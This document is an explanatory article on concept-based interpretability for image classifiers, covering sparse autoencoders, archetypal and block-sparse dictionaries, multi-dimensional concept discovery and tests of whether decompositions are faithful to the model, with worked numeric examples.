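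When Akash and colleagues applied their method to the patches of ViT-B/16, a transformer, many heatmaps spread over the background or the whole object. The heatmap for "large ears", for example, covered an elephant's entire head. After reconstruction, the predictions agreed with the original ones 98% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the concepts describe what the transformer uses. The classifier reads the class token, which the researchers had left unchanged, and removing the patch concepts hardly affected the predictions. The researchers conclude that a method for transformers should decompose the information that reaches the class token.

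## Sparse autoencoders and concepts with several dimensions

CRAFT and similar methods factorise the activations of one class at a time, usually into about 25 concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves the same problem with a small neural network. Because it learns from batches of activations, a single dictionary with thousands of concept vectors can cover every class.

### One patch through a sparse autoencoder

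The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation x into one coefficient per concept. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the coefficients. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe the basic version, which in this notation is

u = ReLU(Ex + b)  and  x̂ = Vu + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the columns of V are the concept vectors. Training adjusts E, V, b and c to minimise

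‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |uᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so the user decides how many concepts can be active at a time.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and a dictionary with three concept vectors: stripes (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and sky (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same vectors as its weights, and b and c are zero. A patch of sky has the activation (2.6, 4.3), and k is 1.

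| Concept | Encoder | After TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 × 2.6 + 0 × 4.3 = 2.6 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 × 2.6 + 1 × 4.3 = 4.3 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 4.3 = 5 | 5 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which leaves a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. Coefficients of 3 for stripes and 4 for grass would also produce (3, 4), but they add up to 7 instead of 5, so the penalty also favors sky.

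The encoder computes the coefficients in a single pass, whereas NMF solves an optimisation problem for every new activation. However, the encoder's coefficients may not be the best ones for the dictionary.

### What a larger dictionary gains

The example has more concepts than neurons, which an SAE needs if the layer stores its features in superposition. A dictionary of 25 vectors for a layer of 2,048 neurons can separate only a small part of such a mixture. A shared dictionary also uses the same grass vector for zebras, oxen and lawnmowers, so a researcher can compare how much each class depends on it. Separate factorisations would produce a different grass vector for each class, and the researcher would have to match them up.

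A shared dictionary can also contain concepts for whole groups of classes. Olson and colleagues looked for these in the class token of a 40-layer DINOv2 model. For each SAE concept, they found the smallest category in ImageNet's category tree that contained all the classes activating the concept, then calculated what share of that category's classes activated it. The share exceeded 99% for 479 of 491,520 SAE concepts, 6 of 491,520 random directions, and none of the model's 61,440 original dimensions.

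These are only about 0.1% of the SAE concepts, and a concept that responds to just one class automatically gets a perfect score. Clearer evidence comes from layer 36, where 90 concepts each completely covered a category of several classes. The categories included whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays.

### Dead features and nested dictionaries

Some of an SAE's concepts, often called features, can be dead, meaning their coefficients are zero for every activation. A dead feature never contributes to a reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no information about how to improve it. Olson and colleagues increased the sparsity penalty gradually at the start of training to keep more features alive.

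Enlarging a dictionary can also change which concepts it contains. A small SAE might learn one vector for all dogs. A larger one might instead learn a vector for each breed, because a beagle vector reconstructs a beagle more accurately than a general dog vector does.

A nested dictionary, also called a Matryoshka dictionary, is designed to keep both broad and specific concepts. Its training loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, for example one from the first 1,000 concept vectors, one from the first 4,000 and one from all 16,000. The first 1,000 must produce a reconstruction without the others, which encourages them to represent broad concepts such as dogs. Later vectors can then add the breeds.

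### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Training the same SAE twice, with different random starting values, can produce two quite different dictionaries. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured this by pairing each concept vector in one dictionary with one in the other so that the average cosine between partners was as high as possible. An average of 1 means the dictionaries are identical apart from their order.

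One comparison of several methods on DINOv2 used 2,000 concepts and four runs. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are versions of NMF that can handle negative activations.

| Method | Variance reproduced | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

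Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that an agreement of about 0.5 means that half the concepts return and unrelated ones replace the other half. But the average would be the same if every vector turned by about 60 degrees. Either way, a researcher who names a concept from one run may not find it in the next. In one pair of runs, the closest match for the second most important "rabbit" concept had a cosine of only 0.58.

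An archetypal SAE prevents concept vectors from pointing just anywhere. The researchers first use k-means to summarise the activations as 32,000 averages, called centroids. Every concept vector must then be a weighted average of these centroids, with weights that are not negative and sum to 1. The relaxed version adds a small correction of limited length:

V = WC + Λ

In this formula, the rows of V are the concept vectors, the rows of C are the centroids, W contains the weights, and Λ contains the corrections. For example, if the centroids for two kinds of fur are (4, 0) and (2, 2), a concept might be their midpoint, (3, 1), plus a correction of (0.1, 0).

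The relaxed version reproduced almost as much variance as the TopK SAE and was far more consistent across runs, although 2% of its features were dead. Some of this consistency may come from how the dictionary is initialized. In the published pseudocode, every concept vector starts at a centroid, so two runs with the same centroids start with the same dictionary.

A dictionary could be consistent and still be wrong, so the researchers also made collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 objects. They gave each SAE as many concepts as there were objects and tested whether some concept detected each one. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for the TopK SAE. Most objects are missing from any one collage, so a detector that never responded would already be right 56% to 80% of the time, which makes the gap more impressive than it may seem.

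### 32,000 concepts in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used an archetypal dictionary to study DINOv2. Their version of the model produces 261 activations of 768 numbers for each image: 256 for patches, one for the class token and four for registers, which are extra activations that belong to no patch. Their SAE had 32,000 concept vectors and could use eight of them for each activation. Trained on ImageNet, it reproduced more than 88% of the activations' variance.

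The researchers added linear layers to DINOv2 for classifying images, outlining objects (segmentation) and estimating depth. They scored each concept's importance for an output with the same formula as the stripe score in the zebra example. The tasks relied on largely different concepts. Classification used the most concepts, probably because it has the most outputs.

In classification, one of the three most important concepts for classes such as rabbit, fox and cat was one the researchers call "Elsewhere". It is active on many patches around the animal but not on the animal itself, and seems to indicate that the object is in the picture but not in that patch. The concept does not simply detect background, because it disappeared from the surrounding patches when the researchers covered the animal.

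An Elsewhere concept's value at a patch of grass or snow depends on the animal, because attention has carried information across the image. Seeing only a map of the patches where the concept is active could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the classifier relies on the grass or snow. Covering parts of the image reveals the dependence on the animal.

For segmentation, the 50 most important concepts all followed the outlines of objects, as different as an ear, a tower and a sea urchin's spine. Their vectors also lay close together.

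Fel and colleagues altered images to remove particular depth clues, for example by blurring away shadows, and recorded how DINOv2's concepts responded. The important concepts formed three main groups, which responded to converging lines, to shadows and to changes between fine and coarse texture, though some responded to a mixture. DINOv2 had learned all three kinds of clue without any depth measurements.

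Hundreds of concepts were active only on the registers, but just one was exclusive to the class token. Many of the register concepts corresponded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style.

### Evidence against sparse, nearly perpendicular directions

SAEs are usually justified by the linear representation hypothesis, in which each activation combines a few of many nearly perpendicular directions. Fel and colleagues found several departures from this picture:

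- Three concepts were active across the whole dataset. They indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.
- Many concept vectors were more similar to one another than random vectors would be, especially among concepts used for the same task.
- Some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as the concepts for white and black shirts.
- The dictionary concentrated on relatively few dimensions, although it had enough vectors to cover all 768 many times over.

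The opposite pairs are a mild problem for the hypothesis. An SAE cannot use negative coefficients, so it needs two vectors to represent both ends of a single scale from white to black.

The method may explain some of the similarity between vectors. *Archetypal SAE* compared vectors made from averages of real activations with those of a TopK SAE. The averaged vectors were more alike, with a coherence of 0.97 against 0.73. They also filled fewer dimensions, with a stable rank (roughly, the number of dimensions a set of vectors fills evenly) of 6 against 142. Both sets of vectors described the same model, so these properties are not reliable evidence about DINOv2.

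Evidence that does not depend on a dictionary is more convincing. The researchers plotted the patches of single images along the main directions in which their activations varied. Neighbouring patches formed smooth, connected shapes that often followed the objects. These shapes remained after the researchers removed the two dimensions in which DINOv2 stores position by its last layers, so position alone does not explain them. However, smooth shapes could also appear under the linear hypothesis if neighbouring patches shared concepts whose coefficients changed gradually.

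### Sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, which replaces directions with landmarks that they call archetypes. Landmarks belong to groups, such as animals, colours or positions. A patch's activation is the sum of a few weighted averages, each taken over the landmarks in a different group.

Suppose the animal group has landmarks at (4, 0) for a rabbit and (0, 4) for a cat, and the depth group has (1, 1) for near and (3, 3) for far. A patch that is three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter cat, halfway between near and far, has the activation

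(3, 1) + (2, 2) = (5, 3)

Here the weights in each group sum to 1, so no activation can be more rabbit-like than the rabbit landmark, whereas the coefficient on an ordinary concept vector can grow without limit. If this is right, pushing an activation far enough in a "rabbit" direction will produce an activation the model never computes.

The design of a transformer partly supports the idea. Each attention head outputs a weighted average and the layer adds these outputs together, so the result of an attention step has exactly this form. The final activation may not have this form, because the running total also includes the outputs of earlier layers and the neuron steps.

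The researchers call their experimental evidence preliminary. Straight lines between two activations quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths through chains of similar activations stayed close to it, partly because every stop on such a path is a real activation. In another test, mixtures of ten landmarks reconstructed an image's patches more accurately than the SAE did, but the method chose new landmarks for every image, whereas the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images.

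Even if the hypothesis is true, activations alone may not reveal the groups. Adding every point of one triangle to every point of the same triangle turned upside down produces a hexagon, but adding three line segments can produce the same hexagon. A researcher who sees only that the activations form a hexagon cannot tell whether the model has two groups of three landmarks or three groups of two. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between such possibilities.

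### Why one direction may be too few

Properties that vary around a circle pose a simpler difficulty. A curve in a picture can face any angle from 0 to 360 degrees. Suppose a layer stores a curve at angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). No single direction in the layer's activation space can represent the angle, because curves at different angles can get the same score. For example, curves at 90 and 270 degrees both score zero on the direction for 0 degrees.

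An SAE can cover the circle with several concept vectors. With eight evenly spaced vectors and one active at a time, a curve halfway between two of them leaves about 15% of its squared length unexplained. Sixteen vectors reduce this to about 4%, but the dictionary then lists sixteen concepts where the model may have one. Two coordinates would describe every curve exactly. The length of the pair would show how strongly a curve is present, and its angle which way the curve faces.

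### Multi-dimensional concept discovery

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, let a concept occupy a subspace, which is a line, a plane or a similar flat space with more dimensions. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect activations from many positions in a set of images and express each one as a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible. Activations in the same subspace tend to use one another, so this shows which ones to group.
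2. Apply PCA to each group to find a few vectors that span its subspace. The method estimates the number of dimensions separately for each concept.
3. Assign all directions perpendicular to every concept to a remainder.

An activation then splits into one part per concept plus a remainder. At the last layer, each part's contribution to the logit is its dot product with the class weights. For example, suppose a concept spans the first two of three neurons, the activation is (1, 2, 1), and the class weights are (2, 1, 2). The concept contributes 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and the remainder contributes 1 × 2 = 2, so the logit is 6.

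The remainder guarantees that the scores add up to the logit, apart from the constant b, whatever the concepts are. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are right. A more informative measure is

completeness = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

where w⊥ is the part of the class weights that lies in the remainder. In the example, this is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56. Vielhaben and colleagues add concepts until the completeness reaches 0.5, so half of the squared length of the weights can still lie outside the concepts.

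In one photograph of a police van, a ResNet-50's concepts appeared to show the windows and markings, more of the markings, the blue lights, a building and the tyres. The first two contributed most to the logit. Only the remainder, which mainly covered the background, lowered it.

The researchers compared versions of their method with ACE on ten ImageNet classes. They filled in the image regions of each concept, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. With PCA or with subspaces forced to be perpendicular, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, because that concept covered the whole object. Among the other methods, accuracy fell faster with MCD than with a k-means version or ACE. ACE was at a disadvantage because it has no importance scores for single images, so the researchers had to rank its concepts by their scores for the whole class.

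### HU-MCD

MCD locates concepts on the coarse grid of the last layer, so its maps look blocky. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, introduces HU-MCD, which starts with image segments. The Segment Anything Model, a network trained partly on outlines that people drew, divides each picture into objects and parts. HU-MCD then groups the segments' activations and scores the groups as MCD does.

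HU-MCD processes a segment without ACE's grey background by sending the segment's outline through the network along with the image. After the first layer, it discards values that depend only on the area outside the segment. The first layer still uses a narrow band around the segment, because removing that band could also remove the segment's shape.

Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD on ResNet-50 with 400 training images from each of the same ten classes. They showed 41 people a picture with a highlighted region and asked which of five concepts the region belonged to.

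| Method | Correct answers | Concepts rated recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% |

People recognised half of MCD's concepts but had trouble telling them apart, because several concepts for the same class looked alike. HU-MCD also did better than the other two methods when the researchers deleted concepts in order of importance. When they added concepts to an empty image, HU-MCD did at least as well as MCD. One of HU-MCD's concepts for "tailed frog" was human hands, which suggests that the classifier uses a shortcut.

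Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clearer concepts to the segmentation model. That model divides images into objects much as people do, so HU-MCD may miss properties that don't follow object boundaries, such as lighting. The importance scores also require a layer followed only by linear operations, as in MCD.

### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, brought subspaces to large dictionaries. Their block-sparse featurizers work like SAEs but group the coefficients into blocks, for example of three. The model keeps the k blocks with the greatest length and sets the others to zero. The coefficients in an active block can take any value, positive or negative, so the block can represent a full circle.

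They built three versions. The vanilla version has a separate encoder and decoder, as an SAE does. The Grassmannian version makes the vectors within each block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The Group Lasso version shortens every block instead of keeping a fixed number:

new block = max(1 − θ/length, 0) × old block

With θ = 1, the block (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), while the block (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and becomes (0, 0).

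Fel and colleagues first added together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres, and tried to recover each shape's contribution. The three versions of the new method explained 93% to 97% of the variance in these contributions, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. The artificial data followed the method's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works when they hold but doesn't show whether real models satisfy them.

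### How many dimensions does a concept have?

Larger blocks always improve the reconstruction, so the researchers compared block sizes by counting the bits needed to transmit an activation with a given accuracy. The count includes the list of active blocks, the coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks shorten the list, since choosing 2 of 1,000 blocks of four takes about 19 bits, while choosing 8 of 4,000 separate vectors takes about 80. But each active block has more coefficients to send.

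For DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested. Blocks allowed 16 dimensions effectively used only about three on average.

Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most concepts in these vision models have several dimensions. But a block could also have several dimensions because it combines separate properties that often appear together, such as water and boats, which would take fewer bits to transmit as one block. An average of three dimensions therefore does not show that each block holds a single concept.

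Individual blocks provide better evidence, such as one in InceptionV1 that covered curves facing every direction. Each known curve neuron responds to only some of these directions, and SAE concepts fill most of the gaps. Fel and colleagues interpret the neurons and the SAE concepts as parts of one continuous property, which would explain why an SAE found curve detectors that were missing among the neurons.

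The researchers also split the block's output into patterns that repeat once, twice and three times as a curve rotates through a full turn. These patterns accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the output's variance. The second pattern is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated 180 degrees, which could explain why some curve neurons respond to both.

The team searched DINOv3 for blocks that tracked lighting. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun around them. One block's length followed the amount of sunlight on the object at every height of the sun, and another tracked cast shadows. Both were active for all twelve models, including a teapot and a cow, so they did not depend on one object's shape.

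### Fragmented concepts

A few months later, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that SAEs have a problem even if concepts are single directions. An SAE encodes each patch separately, and its training loss is added up over the patches, so shuffling an image's patches would not change the loss. The loss therefore doesn't reward the SAE for explaining two neighbouring patches of grass with the same concept, and its map of grass may have holes that other concepts fill.

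Their Spatial-SAE divides each patch's coefficients into a smooth part s, shared with the neighbours, and a local part r for details such as edges and small objects. The encoder estimates the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, then uses the patch itself to explain what is left. Training adds a penalty proportional to

Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

over all pairs of neighbouring patches i and j. For four patches in a row with smooth grass coefficients of 2, 2, 2 and 2, the sum is zero. For 2, 0, 2 and 0, it is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. A second penalty favours contrast between neighbours in the local part.

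The researchers compared Spatial-SAE with four ordinary SAE types on artificial data with known concepts. It recovered the concepts better in 96% of matched comparisons, although the data had spatial patterns built in. On DINOv2, they found the concept that best detected each labelled class of object or surface, and expressed its score as a percentage of a trained linear classifier's score. Spatial-SAE raised the average for TopK from 57.5 to 65.4, and raised a measure of how consistently the concepts covered whole regions from 15.5 to 25.9. Both measures also improved for the other three types.

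Spatial-SAE reconstructed DINOv2's activations less accurately than the ordinary SAE did. The gap in explained variance grew from 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image to 0.37 for those that change quickly. Mencattini and colleagues accept this loss because they expect concepts to cover regions. But the DINOv2 concepts that matter most for segmentation are narrow outlines. Both of the paper's main measures use labels that cover whole regions, so they could improve even if the dictionary lost some of the detail that segmentation needs.

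### The case for single directions

Spatial-SAE addresses fragmented maps while still using one direction per concept, so fragmentation alone is not a reason to switch to blocks. Archetypal dictionaries likewise address instability without adding dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun acknowledge that straight lines are about the simplest possible units, are easy to compute with and have taken SAEs quite far. They also report that SAEs break up curved concepts more than they lose them. A later analysis can regroup the pieces, but this takes extra computation.

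Single directions are also easier to interpret. An SAE concept has one coefficient per patch, which a researcher can rank, display or multiply by a class weight. A block has several coefficients per patch, and rotating its vectors changes all of them without changing the block's contribution. Fel and colleagues therefore have to apply PCA to each block before they can interpret positions within it. For a property that is either present or absent, a block requires this extra work but provides no more information than a single direction.

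Thomas Fel co-wrote the DINOv2 study and the papers on archetypal dictionaries, block-sparse featurizers and fragmentation, so much of the recent evidence against standard SAEs comes from overlapping teams. The case for concepts with several dimensions is strongest where researchers can vary a property themselves, as they did with the angle of a curve and the position of the sun. For most of the 32,000 concepts in a dictionary, nobody has done such an experiment.

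## Testing whether a decomposition matches the model

Two plausible decompositions of the same model can disagree. For a ResNet-34 classifying pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, whereas *FACE* ranked the fur on the body first. Researchers need to compare each decomposition with measurable data, such as the model's activations, its outputs or human labels for images, because looking at the concepts cannot show which ranking is right.

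### Reconstructed activations

The simplest check is to rebuild the activations from the concepts and measure the error. However, the size of the error doesn't determine how much it changes the classifier's output. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose weights to the zebra logit are (50, 0). An error of (0.1, 0) changes the logit by 5, while an error of (0, 1), which is ten times as large, doesn't change it.

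A better check is to run the rest of the model on the rebuilt activations. *FACE* did this with images that ResNet-34 had classified with 100% accuracy. With CRAFT's reconstructions, accuracy on pictures of trains fell to 40%. With FACE's own, it stayed at 100% for every class, as expected, because FACE penalises changed predictions. The penalty also limits how much the probabilities can change. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities is ε, their absolute differences add up to at most √(2ε), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a total difference of at most 0.2.

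Even a perfect reconstruction does not show that the concepts are the right units, because many different sets of vectors can rebuild the same activations and would give the same predictions.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

Concept deletion tests the importance scores. A researcher sets the coefficient of the most important concept to zero, rebuilds the activation, runs the rest of the model and records the output, then repeats this with the next concept. In the crop of legs in grass, stripes contributed 3 to the logit and grass contributed 1. Deleting stripes first takes the logit from 4 to 1 to 0, while deleting grass first takes it from 4 to 3 to 0. Concept insertion starts from an activation of zeros and adds the most important concepts first, which gives 0, 3 and 4. The usual score is the area under the curve of these outputs, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

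This test is easy to pass at the last layer. Each concept adds a fixed amount to the logit there, so deleting the largest contributions first always produces the steepest fall. Fel and colleagues proved that occlusion, integrated gradients and two other methods achieve the best possible score at this layer. The same reasoning applies even if the concept vectors are meaningless, so the score doesn't measure whether the concepts are good.

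Comparing different dictionaries is harder still. A dictionary that puts the whole object into one concept also produces a steep fall, as the PCA version of MCD did. *FaCT* (2025) points out that importance scores can be compared fairly only if they use the same concepts from the same layer. Deletion methods also differ. CRAFT sets coefficients to zero, ACE paints image regions grey, and MCD fills them with invented background. *ConEx* (2026) masks or reveals regions in 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. Scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

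*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues that deletion is unreliable, partly because the baseline, usually zero, may not remove the concept. In SCoCCA, which subtracts the average image first, a coefficient of zero means an average amount of the concept. If a dictionary has split stripes into two vectors, deleting one leaves the other. Painting grey over a zebra removes its stripes but leaves a zebra-shaped patch. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) cites the ROAD benchmark, which showed that the shape of a deleted region can reveal the class.

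The other reason is that the altered image or activation may be unlike any real one, which is also a problem for pixel scores. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers hid a model's reliance on an undesirable feature of real inputs by changing its behaviour on unrealistic ones. The problem is probably worst for altered pixels and early layers. After the last layer, only a weighted sum remains, which cannot respond erratically to an unusual activation.

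One remedy, ROAR, retrains the model on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but the test then applies to the retrained model, not the original. Another, used in the video study, regenerates the input without the content in question and compares the result with deleting the same amount of content at random. Like DEPICT, this method depends on how well the generator works.

Deletion scores can also mislead when the model itself is weak. Alshami and colleagues set the concepts of six bottleneck models to zero, one after another. On PartImageNet, the three hard bottlenecks had nearly perfect deletion scores of 0.008 to 0.010, but only because they were about 10% accurate before any concepts were removed. One soft model scored 0.502, against 0.062 for the standard soft bottleneck, because its accuracy fell slowly. Its concepts may have carried overlapping information, or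 zeros may not have fully removed them, and the score is not enough to tell which.

### Predicting the output from the explanation alone

Kumar and Ahuja propose a test called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), which does not delete anything. It asks how well someone could work out the model's output from the explanation. For class i, the predicted logit is

ŷᵢ = bᵢ + Σₖ αᵢₖ × pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is how much of the class's concept k the image contains, αᵢₖ is the importance that the explanation gives to that concept, and bᵢ is the model's own constant. The formula has no trainable parts, so it cannot make up for a poor explanation.

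An explanation can get a perfect score and still be uninformative. If the zebra weights are (3, 4), they have length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). An explanation could use that direction as its only zebra concept, with an importance of 5. The activation (2, 1) contains 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units of the concept, so the formula gives 5 × 2 = 10, which equals 3 × 2 + 4 × 1. This explanation is completely faithful, but a reader learns from it only that the picture looks like a zebra. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with a study of interpretability.

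SURF measures the error in two ways. The logit error is the average absolute difference between true and predicted logits over all classes. The probability error is

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where pᵢ and p̂ᵢ are the true and predicted probabilities of class i. It runs from 0 to 1. If the model gives zebra, horse and cow probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation implies 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the error is 0.2 although both favour zebra. Logits have a different scale in every model, which makes the first measure hard to interpret, while the second can overlook errors in unlikely classes.

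To test the measure, Kumar and Ahuja used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. They started with the perfect explanation, then replaced its importances with random numbers, and then replaced its concepts as well. If the measure is sound, the error should grow at each step. The table gives the probability errors.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
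|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the activation and passes it to the model's last layer, so it never uses the importances. ConceptSHAP, an earlier method for discovering concepts, trains a network with a million parameters to rebuild the activation. Its measure gave the random explanation a much lower probability error than the perfect one, although the logit error rose sharply.

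SURF passes, but its probability error is almost as high for random importances as for a fully random explanation, so this error hardly distinguishes between poor explanations. The logit error separates the two better, at 2.70 and 3.17 respectively. Even with random importances, the top class from SURF's formula matched the model's 97.5% of the time, so top-1 agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

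### The SURF benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then gave each method five concepts per class on the same network. The SAE had 505 concepts shared among the 101 classes and could use five at a time.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
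| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 | 6.3% |

Every method except ConceptSHAP nearly always identified the model's chosen class, but CRAFT's probability error was close to that of a random explanation. Rank correlation, which measures how closely the explanation's ranking of the classes matches the model's, was low even for the SAE.

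Part of CRAFT's error may come from the units of its importance scores. Kumar and Ahuja used Sobol indices as CRAFT's importances and TCAV scores as ICE's. A Sobol index is a share of variance and a TCAV score is a share of images, so neither is meant to be multiplied by a coefficient and summed to give a logit. Suppose the true logits of two classes are 10 and 2, and the explanation gives 1 and 0.2. The order is right, but the probability of the top class falls from almost 1 to 0.69. For MCD and HU-MCD, the importances were dot products of concept vectors with class weights, which do have the right units. Still, a reader who sees a Sobol index of 0.9 next to a concept has no other rule for getting from it to the output, and SURF measures that gap.

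It is also debatable whether class-specific methods should have to predict every class. CRAFT fits its zebra dictionary to pictures that the model classifies as zebras. SURF uses the same dictionary to predict the zebra logit of a picture of an accordion, a use CRAFT was not designed for. Kumar and Ahuja name this as a main cause of the errors. The requirement is fair for explaining why the model chose "zebra" over "horse", since that choice depends on both logits. For someone who only wants to know which parts of a zebra raise the zebra logit, a score of 0.878 makes CRAFT look worse than it is.

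SURF's restriction to the final layer is a more serious limit. For earlier layers, the model's output is not a weighted sum of the concepts, so SURF cannot test whether a dictionary there is faithful. Kumar and Ahuja leave this to future work. An additive explanation should be easiest to get right at the final layer, though, so large errors there are a bad sign.

The SAE's lead does not hold everywhere. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* reports a probability error for the SAE of 0.226 on InceptionV3 but 0.567 on VGG11, an older convolutional network. On a task with several yes-or-no attributes per face, MCD agreed with the model 96.6% of the time and the SAE 81.9%. For a vision transformer that estimates age, the SAE's predictions differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average.

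Only MCD and HU-MCD became steadily more faithful as the number of concepts grew, and their gains soon levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many, although it had done better in its own paper's deletion tests.

### Matching concepts to labels

None of these tests shows whether a concept called "stripes" responds to stripes. People often judge this from the images that activate a concept most, but random features can look meaningful too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained and untrained SAEs on four layers of CLIP. Some trained features in two layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from the untrained SAEs was not always sharp.

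In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with human labels for the 312 bird attributes in CUB and the 80 object categories in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They treated each feature as on or off in an image and looked for features that were on in the same images that had a given label.

A single feature may cover only part of a label, so the method can combine several. It chooses the feature that best matches the label, removes the labelled images that this feature covers, and looks for another feature that matches the rest. The combination counts as active if any of its features is active. To avoid features that are often active on images without the label, the method weights precision (the share of a feature's active images that carry the label) more heavily than recall (the share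 of labelled images in which the feature is active).

Suppose images 1 to 4 show a striped belly. Feature A is active in images 1 and 2, feature B in 3 and 4, and feature C in 1, 2, 3 and 5. If precision and recall have equal weight, the method chooses C first, and every later combination keeps C's false positive in image 5. If precision has more weight, the method chooses A and then B, which together match the label exactly.

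A match could still be a coincidence. For example, a feature for tennis courts would match the label "sports ball" quite well, and the team found one SAE feature whose top images for that label all had to do with tennis. They therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled property. The generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After checking, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained.

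TAPAScore measures whether the matched features respond correctly. If the spotted features switch on in 40% of the pairs that add spots, and the solid features switch off in 30% of the pairs that remove a solid breast, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, because the scene pairs only remove objects.

The score fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and the matching scores also clearly dropped. A widely used score for whether each feature has a single meaning hardly changed. A measure of how well an SAE preserves similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

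Klotz and colleagues also compared four types of SAE with 128 to 4,096 features. They subtracted the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because having more features produces more chance matches. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The extra features therefore correlated with the labels without responding to the properties the labels describe. The decline was milder for DINOv2, and one type of SAE improved with size in some settings. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs with a moderate number of features.

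That advice may not apply to dictionaries like the 32,000 concepts found in DINOv2. The bird SAEs were trained on a small, specialised dataset, and the larger ones showed signs of overfitting. The edits are also imperfect. In a blind recheck of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, the reviewers rejected about 10%. Features matched to attributes that an edit should have left alone still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. A feature for something nobody labelled, such as lighting, cannot match any attribute, even if it describes the model well.

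### Concept cones

Labels can also provide a reference when a concept bottleneck model uses them to learn a direction for each labelled concept. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, ask whether an SAE that never saw the labels can reproduce those directions.

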